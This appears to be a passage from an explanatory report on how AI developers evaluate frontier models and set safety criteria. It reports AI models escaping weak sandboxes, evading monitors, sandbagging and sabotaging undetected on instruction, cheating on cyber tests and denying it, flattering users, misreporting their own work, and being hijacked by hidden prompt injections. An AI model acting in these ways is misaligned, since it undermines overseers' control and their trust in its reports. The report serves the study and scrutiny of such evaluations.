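Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's two latest models on 9 November. Their system card covers biology, cyber, AI research, alignment and influence campaigns, as Mowshowitz's review shows. One cyber test used 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

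Anthropic also gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement for the nine or ten weeks between the last two versions. However, Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

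OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its staff's work. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested its monitors by instructing Astra to evade them. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Because OpenAI had told the model to misbehave, these results show only its ability to do so. They also matter for the other tests, because a model that can hide its abilities could get a capability score that is too low.

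For the remaining seven companies, the table is current as of June, and newer models may have been tested differently. xAI's column is the oldest of the five with results because it relies on a card from November 2025.

### Why uplift trials are rare

The bottom row of the table, for uplift trials, is empty, even though these trials come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this added capability to new rungs on a ladder that every attacker has already partly built.

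Developers have run such trials in the past. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether the model could act as an "expert creative biologist". In another trial, it had PhD-level experts work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic ran neither trial for Opus 4.7, the next version. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card.

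In the best-known recent trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The institute describes what is probably the same trial. In its account, Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial with funding and coordination from the Frontier Model Forum, the comparison group had only the internet, and the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

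This result is reassuring about those models, since written tests can't capture the manual skill that laboratory work demands. But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 10% of people with only the internet would finish the tasks, and that the AI doubles this to 20%. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would be more likely than not to find no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the AI would need to raise the completion rate to about 28%. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

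The trial also shows why developers seldom run such trials before a release. Its results, published in February 2026, covered models from mid-2025. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart, so a trial lasting several months would still be running when the next model was released.

Trials are also expensive, because they require participants, supervisors and, for practical work, a laboratory. That may be why the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for Panoplia's trial instead of leaving one company to fund it.

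Experiments on people also raise ethical problems. Google DeepMind had an ethics committee review its manipulation study. In biology, researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar skills. To measure the worst case, they also need to give participants a model without its usual protections, which limits whom they can safely recruit.

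A trial also might not change Anthropic's decision. The company already applies its protections against known biological weapons to its strongest models, so proof that Mythos helps novices would confirm the need for a precaution it has taken. The case for a trial is stronger at the next threshold, CB-2, where Anthropic still has to decide whether its model can replace rare experts.

Anthropic ran an exercise with teams of experts for Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its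 ideas were.

The exercise is informative, but it is weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial because its figures for work without the model are estimates by graders and participants, which may be wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but doubts that this method would show in advance that a future model does.

### Bias, mental health and other everyday harms

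Most of the harms that people already attribute to AI don't appear in the table. For example, families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. One of the index's expert graders criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said the usual focus was out of touch with real risks, including deaths.

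The institute justifies concentrating on severe risks by arguing that market forces are often enough to deal with more routine problems, while rare catastrophes require deliberate foresight. A company can't wait for a biological attack and then correct its model. But the lawsuits are a reason to doubt that the market handles everyday harms well. A user in distress may not be able to judge a chatbot's safety, and a company may learn of the damage only when a family sues.

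*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' own reporting of evaluations for bias, fairness, privacy, environmental costs and labour was sparse and often superficial. In areas such as environmental impact, it was also declining. The study drew on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 sources from outside evaluators, and interviews with developers.

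Outsiders can partly make up for this, because anyone with access to a model can test whether it treats groups of people differently. But they can't easily measure how much energy the developer used to train the model or find out how it treated the workers who labelled the data, so the developer may be the only source for this information.

Mental health is an area where some developers do test in detail. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which no single message shows what the user intends but the whole conversation does. It also ran tests for users under 18 in six categories:

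- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance on the model
- sexual content
- gore
- age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI built these tests from especially hard cases, so it warns that the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The tests also measure how well the model's answers follow OpenAI's standards, not how teenagers fare after months of using it.

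The Future of Life Institute's index has similar gaps. Its grades for "current harms" are based largely on outside benchmarks, plus a record of incidents. The institute admits that this probably understates the harm, because it largely misses effects that are hard to measure, such as those on education or on people's ability to think for themselves.

Disclosure laws may widen the difference. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company with limited staff will probably prioritise results it has to publish.

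### Chinese developers and Mistral

The four columns on the right of the table are almost empty because the institute found no published results from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and it confirmed that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

Chinese companies must also carry out different assessments under national regulations, which require providers of generative AI to register their algorithms, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and have their models refuse certain requests. The standard with the 1,000 test questions supports these assessments. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules. Penalties under those rules can reach 50 million yuan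 or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service.

According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the severe risks in the table. They appear mainly in drafts and guidance:

- A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as high-risk capabilities. The specific tests it requires, however, are about cyberattacks.
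- The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national guidance document, recommends regular safety testing and asks developers to check for possible loss of control.

A company could therefore do everything that Chinese law requires and still have a dash in every row. Its legal duties give it less reason to publish a Western-style system card. But meeting them doesn't show that its models are safe from misuse in biology, because a model can pass a test for forbidden content and still give useful advice on growing a virus.

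A developer whose models are weaker than others already on the market also has less reason to run expensive tests for new dangers. It still has some reason, because a model may be unusually good at one dangerous task or have weaker safeguards than a more capable rival. The institute chose companies for its index partly by their position on a public leaderboard and partly to represent different regions. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but stayed in the index because of its continued investment.

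Mistral is French, so Chinese law can't explain its empty column. The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice all overlap with rows in the table, but the European Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute's reviewers also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which makes it more plausible that the company ran few of these tests, though it would be unfair to treat the empty column as proof.

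## How a risk is turned into a criterion

A developer needs a criterion to judge whether a test result is acceptable. The criterion consists of a measure and a pass mark that the developer sets. Two companies with different pass marks could run the same biology questions on equally capable models, and only one might conclude that it needs stronger safeguards.

### Harm, measure and pass mark

A developer writing a criterion has to choose which harm counts, how to measure it, and where to set the pass mark. Each choice can change whether the same model passes. Larch, the invented model, lied to users in 20% of test conversations. Suppose each conversation had ten replies, Larch never lied more than once per conversation, and in 1% of all conversations the lie hid Larch's actions from the people supervising it.

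| What the developer changes | Criterion | Larch's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lies in fewer than 10% of conversations | 20% | Fail |
| The pass mark | Lies in fewer than 25% of conversations | 20% | Pass |
| The measure | Lies in fewer than 10% of replies | 2% | Pass |
| The harm | Hides its own actions in fewer than 10% of conversations | 1% | Pass |

Real measures differ in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a fast ChatGPT model released in May. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the model, 96.3% of its replies complied with OpenAI's policy. If violations occurred at random, more than half of all conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. Violations probably cluster, so the true share of conversations is likely to be lower, but it would still be higher than the 3.7% of replies that broke the policy.

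The choice of harm can matter just as much. In August, xAI (2025) focused its framework on weapons or cyberattacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) adopted California's legal definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would meet only the December threshold for casualties.

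Ideally, a company derives a pass mark from its risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept for a given amount of harm. It can then write if-then rules that require a model's protections to reach a set level if its abilities reach a given level. But Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' frameworks below 25% on defining a tolerance, partly because the frameworks attached no measurable conditions to words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

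Companies that have not set a risk tolerance tend to borrow a reference point. Both Anthropic and OpenAI compare their models' scores on SecureBio's virology questions with an expert baseline. The baseline is easy to understand, but it reflects how well experts do on the test and isn't based on an estimate of how much harm a model with that score could cause.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI had a numerical pass mark for loss of control, which makes it unusually easy to examine. Under the August 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a model might correctly state that a product has injured people, and then deny it when asked to write as the manufacturer's spokesperson.

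xAI gave several reasons for measuring loss of control in this way. It considers exact scenarios speculative and hard to specify, so it measures traits that could make many of them worse, such as deception and sycophancy. It also pointed out that realistic tests are hard to build, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. The framework named a sycophancy test too, but gave it no pass mark.

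*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies when a user pressures it may just be too compliant, and one that secretly pursued its own aims could answer MASK's questions honestly and pass. The benchmark is still somewhat relevant, because people who supervise a model depend on what it tells them, but it covers only a small part of the risk.

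The pass mark is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, and xAI did not explain why it set the limit at 50%.

An addendum to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records that, a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These could be good reasons for a separate criterion for coding models, but the framework contained no such exception at the time, and a coding agent that misreports its work is a fairly direct example of the problem the criterion addresses.

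xAI kept the MASK threshold in December 2025 and repeated its plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Six months later xAI (2026) removed the numerical thresholds it had, including one for biology and chemistry. The current framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving figures, and it leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. It doesn't explain the change. xAI may have concluded, like its critics, that MASK was a poor measure. But California requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and it is much easier to show that a company missed a number than that it made a poor overall judgement.

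### Persuasion

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder. Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly, because propaganda is old and its effects usually build up slowly over many messages. OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for users, which prohibit manipulating political views, and through safeguards that enforce those rules.

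thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had been one of the strengths of the original framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category, the lower tier for risks that need more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was less critical. He told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

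OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable account of who should deal with persuasion, but a weaker reason to stop measuring it. To know how much depends on a safeguard such as a rule against political manipulation, OpenAI needs some idea of how persuasive its models would be without it.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It is concerned that someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its study of whether a model could change people's beliefs is one way to measure this risk. But a change of belief during an experiment falls far short of large-scale harm, so the study is little help in setting a pass mark. xAI also added manipulation in June 2026, using the terminology of the EU's Code of Practice.

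As a result, an exceptionally persuasive model could trigger a risk process at Google DeepMind but would not trigger one under OpenAI's 2025 framework.

### Automated research at Anthropic

Anthropic kept the same harm in view for Claude Opus 4.7 but no longer relied on its old measure. The company wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under the policy that applied in April 2026, a model crosses the threshold in either of two cases:

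- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- The automation of research greatly speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) still included scores on research tasks, with thresholds based on how long the work would take a person. On one task, Opus 4.7 made a piece of code run 372 times faster, above the 40-hour threshold of 300 times. On another, its compiler passed 71% of complex tests, below the 40-hour threshold of 90%. Opus 4.7 met all the four-hour and eight-hour thresholds and two of the three 40-hour thresholds.

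Anthropic based its decision on the trend in its models' abilities and on staff judgement, not on these scores. It saw no sustained doubling in the rate of improvement, and staff judged that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

One good reason for the change is that short tasks are a poor guide to real research. Anthropic also argues that doubling each person's output would not double the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If models are not improving faster overall, AI probably isn't dramatically accelerating progress.

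But a trend gives a late warning, because the acceleration has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained. The policy also counts only the part of the acceleration that AI caused, which Anthropic must estimate. thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 lies almost exactly on the trend line, whereas Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access, lies above it, so Anthropic had to decide what caused that jump.

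Staff judgement has its own problems, which METR examined for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises several objections:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero would have chosen the same answer.
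- Five people at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify, which could put pressure on employees to change their minds, though METR found no sign of strong pressure in this case.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- AI could accelerate research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

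METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself.

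The criterion for Opus 4.7 addresses METR's last objection because it covers acceleration as well as replacement. But the evidence about staff opinion was thinner, since Anthropic ran no survey on Opus 4.7 and referred to surveys on Mythos Preview instead. In one, 130 employees estimated how much AI had increased their productivity, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. In another, one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations, the same practice that METR had questioned.

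For the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic stopped publishing the task scores and instead gave examples of failures from about 5,600 working sessions. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring code changes when no monitor was running. Such examples are useful evidence that the model can't replace a careful researcher, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model with major weaknesses might still accelerate research. In July 2026, Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5, below the threshold, partly because it was not close to substituting for researchers.

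Opus 4.7 had passed most of the old thresholds by the time its system card appeared, which supports Anthropic's argument that they were too low. It also means outsiders lost a measure they could interpret themselves.

### The missing criterion for sycophancy

A developer can also lack a criterion for a harm that it later regrets. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

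OpenAI had measured the model's performance in mathematics, coding and general conversation, run safety tests that focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, and had experts try the model by hand. It had also given the update to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

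Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable results from other tests. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The comparison between users was misleading here because people often enjoy flattery, so a measure of what users like can improve as a model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the influence of the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' liking for flattery could therefore have helped to make the model sycophantic and also helped it to pass the comparison.

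Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a targeted test. It later added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card includes results for it.

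These are real improvements, but they came after millions of people had used the model. The case also weakens the argument for requiring every criterion to be a number fixed in advance, because the only warning before the release came from people who could not yet cite a measure to support it.

### From lacking dangerous abilities to containing them

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous, or because safeguards will stop people from using it that way. Until spring 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument for biological weapons. Anthropic switched to the second in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind and xAI by late summer. All four accepted that their strongest models might substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon.

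This changed which tests matter. The first argument depends on a low virology score. The second assumes that the model has the ability, so the important questions are whether filters catch dangerous requests, whether attackers can get round them, and whether anyone could steal the model and remove the safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights can hardly use the second argument, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

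Anthropic's work on Opus 4.8 is an example of the shift. In a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview had succeeded for none. Anthropic concluded that its grading software had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It did not upgrade the test, because it already applies protections against known weapons to its new frontier models by default and preferred to spend the effort on tests for novel weapons. That is a sensible priority, but it means that a low score on this test provides little reassurance. The same may be true of the later result for Mythos 5.1.

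A developer can also extend the assumption of danger to weaker models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, a first for the Instant series. OpenAI based the cybersecurity decision on tests in which the model reasoned for much longer than it does in ChatGPT.

Safeguards also need pass marks. Until June 2026, xAI's pass mark was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But a user can reword a refused question and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. A better criterion would measure how much useful help a persistent attacker can get before the developer notices and blocks the account.

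Anthropic has done something similar for risks from a model's own behaviour. Before Opus 4.6, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The second argument is more cautious, but it changes the company's incentive from finding its model weak to finding its safeguards strong. The evidence for safeguards is also harder to publish, because a detailed account of how a filter works, or of how well the company protects a model against theft, could help an attacker.

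### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that many popular safety benchmarks largely track how capable a model is. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to find the single number for each model that best summarised the differences between those scores. This was the model's capability score.
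3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by safety matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, had a correlation of around 80% with capability. A model that knows more will generally do better on both. Neither jailbreak resistance nor sycophancy improved reliably as models became more capable. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that xAI later used, the correlation between safety and capability was strongly negative, because more capable models knew more that could be dangerous. The researchers recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

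The study covered models that are now more than two years old, so its figures don't describe today's systems. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a harm that shrinks as models improve remains a harm, and a developer should know if a particular model is an exception. But the developer deserves little credit for special safety work when the score on such a benchmark rises.

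MASK was in part an answer to this problem. Several of the same researchers helped create it in 2025, including Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI on safety. TruthfulQA can reward a model for knowing the right answer. MASK instead records what a model says without pressure and then checks whether it contradicts itself under pressure, so a model that doesn't know the right answer can still be honest. MASK found that larger models were more accurate but not necessarily more honest. That made it a better measure of honesty, but it did not solve xAI's problem of choosing a measure for loss of control.

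Recent scores also suggest that more capable models aren't automatically safer. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor in six of the eight categories of forbidden content that OpenAI tests, although only two of the drops were statistically significant.

### Justified and convenient changes

Developers sometimes have to change their criteria because tests stop being useful and models acquire new abilities. A company that loosens a criterion for convenience can give the same reasons. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and explanations, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has adapted its criteria or weakened them.

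A measure added after the developer has seen a result deserves a closer look than one chosen in advance. In a test of predicting how well RNA sequences work, Opus 4.8 slightly outscored Mythos Preview, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added a second analysis, limited to the top 5% of sequences, in which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. This supported the conclusion that Opus 4.8, the newer model, was no more dangerous. The reasoning behind the second analysis is good, since a scientist would make only the most promising sequences, but Anthropic introduced it when the first result was awkward.

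Announcing a criterion before the verdict does not guarantee that the developer set it without knowing the likely result. In May 2025, shortly before it had to meet its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The company had not yet declared a verdict, but it presumably had a good idea of what it would be.

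When a developer changes a measure, readers can judge the change for themselves if the old measure is still reported. Anthropic published both RNA scores and continued to apply its original marks to the original measure. OpenAI did something similar when it began adjusting HealthBench scores for answer length, since long answers can earn points without being more useful. It recalculated older models' scores and also published the unadjusted figures. On the version for clinicians, the adjustment reduced GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement over its predecessor from 6.9 points to 5.5.

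Loosening a single criterion may be a correction, but if every revision makes release easier, convenience is the better explanation. xAI's record is mixed because it broadened its definition of catastrophe and added manipulation, but also deleted its numerical limits.

OpenAI introduced "Production Benchmarks" to test for forbidden content because its older "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated. It built the new tests from difficult examples in real use where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The main measure is the share of cases in which the model produces nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids.

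OpenAI published both sets of results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and announced that it would retire the older set, well before it tested GPT-5.5 Instant. This timing counts in its favour, as does the fact that the new tests are harder and make its models look worse. OpenAI marked the two significant drops, in gore and sexual content, and reported a decline in resistance to jailbreaks, though it described that test as still under development.

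OpenAI does less well at keeping the old measure. The GPT-5.5 Instant card no longer includes the Standard evaluations, although even a saturated test can show that a new model has started to fail at something easy. This is thezvi's argument for keeping Anthropic's saturated tests of harmful requests as "sanity" checks.

The larger problem is that OpenAI published no pass mark for the new benchmarks, only a reference to a "safety bar" with no figure attached. In the card, OpenAI compares each model with the one before and calls it comparable if the difference is not statistically significant. This standard is weak because a small test can miss a real decline. The score for hateful content fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, and OpenAI still classed the two models as comparable.

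Small declines can also add up. In the category for sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 92.4%, 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0%. The cases are deliberately hard, and some of the movement may be chance. But in the card, OpenAI tests for significance only against the immediate predecessor, and it found no significant change in this category. Models could get slightly worse with every release and never fail. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing a minimum score, or by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

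## Test conditions and how hard the developer looks

A threshold means little unless the developer also fixes the test conditions. If the alarm threshold for hacking were 50%, Larch, the invented model, would look harmless with one attempt and no tools (10%) but dangerous with ten attempts and tools (60%). Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It includes allowing more attempts, supplying tools, giving the model longer to reason, improving the prompts and training the model further for the task.

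### The number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so it succeeds at least once in 12 tries about 72% of the time. Evaluators call the 10% score pass@1 and the 72% score pass@12. If one company reports 10% at pass@1 and another reports 72% at pass@12, their models may be equally good.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. In practice, a model tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others never. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have given 96%. Readers can't calculate one score from the other,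 so they need the developer to publish both.

Developers count different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5.5 on hacking puzzles, while Meta reported everything from pass@1 to pass@30 for Muse Spark and let the model submit up to 100 answers per puzzle. Anthropic ran ten trials of each Cybench puzzle on Claude Opus 4.7. The institute describes Anthropic's measure as pass@1 in one place and pass@10 in another. Pass@1 is the average over the ten trials, and pass@10 is the share of puzzles solved at least once. The difference is small at a score of 96%, but it could change the conclusion for a weaker model.

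The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and can cheaply run the model again, so a test with many attempts is realistic. Someone following a laboratory protocol might need weeks to discover that it is wrong, so a model that is right once in 12 tries would help them much less. For multiple-choice questions, pass@12 is useless, because a person guessing among four options would get at least one correct answer in 12 tries 97% of the time. An earlier table by the Future of Life Institute shows that in 2025 OpenAI instead reported "consensus@32" for such questions in biology. This score grades the model's most common answer from 32 attempts.

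The number of attempts matters just as much in tests of safeguards, as with xAI's old pass mark for restricted questions. The security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in material that Astra was working with could take control of it. OpenAI reports that the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, single attempts would succeed about 0.6% and 2.1% of the time, so a card with only single-attempt figures would make both models look almost immune to these attacks.

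### Tools and computing time

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux machine with hacking software already installed. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 biology software and search tools for its long virology tasks. Meta ran its sensitive weapons tests on isolated computers without external tools, so the scores are a lower bound on what Muse Spark could do.

OpenAI cautions, for all its capability tests on Astra, that better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. This matters most when a score is close to the threshold. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 in a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly. The conclusion that it falls below the threshold is much safer in the test on which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, where its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

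More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. Google DeepMind ran cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason, and the model did significantly worse with it. A company that tested only Deep Think, expecting it to be the strongest mode, would have underestimated the model.

Tools can also inflate a score by giving the model a way to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 cyber test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software. When asked, the models admitted cheating less than half the time.

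OpenAI found a subtler leak in a test in which models predict which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the models how many candidates were correct, but some interim versions inferred this from a software label containing "single_true". OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and is retiring the test. A developer that looks only at scores could easily miss such a problem.

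### Refusals and helpful-only models

Without a helpful-only model, an evaluator has to decide how to count refusals. OpenAI has a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological threat, with an alarm mark of 80%. Astra's result depends on that decision:

| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 63% |
| Left out | 86% |
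| Counted as right | 90% |

OpenAI published the first and last figures. They correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies, and the middle figure can be calculated from these counts. The middle figure leaves out refusals, as SecureBio does when it tests Astra. OpenAI relies on the highest figure, which assumes that the model knew every answer it withheld. This cautious choice changes the verdict here. On OpenAI's three other tests of help for novices, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 points but did not move any score across its mark.

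A helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, should make it unnecessary to guess how refusals affected a score. In OpenAI's tests related to novel weapons, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 at predicting how mutations change a protein, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, but it did slightly better on the coronavirus test. These differences may be due to chance, or the changes that removed the refusals may have affected other abilities. Testing both versions and using the more worrying score is therefore sensible.

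The public uses something slightly different from either version. Help Net Security reports that when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about biology, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. The risk from an ordinary user therefore depends on the ability of the model Anthropic tested, how often the filters miss a dangerous request, and what Opus 5 will answer.

### Results before and after safeguards

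*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The "before" result indicates how much harm is possible if someone defeats the safeguards or steals the model, and the "after" result indicates whether the safeguards work. A model may also look safe only because it is weak, in which case nobody learns whether the same safeguards would hold on a stronger successor.

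They illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge using chemistry questions from WMDP that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
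|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look alike in the first column, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike in the second. Readers need both columns to see that only GPT-4o is both knowledgeable and compliant. Bowen and colleagues chose their risk thresholds (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance) only for illustration, and they didn't check whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. The example is better evidence for their argument about reporting than for any judgement of the four models, all of which are now old.

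Their review of company reports found that most developers published only one kind of result. The accompanying position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, adds that methods were not standardised and that results were often too vague to inform policy. Reporting has since improved at some of the companies:

- **OpenAI** had published both kinds of result for o1, and did so again for Astra. Its main jailbreak tests, however, cover the model without the extra filters used in the product, so they measure only one layer of protection.
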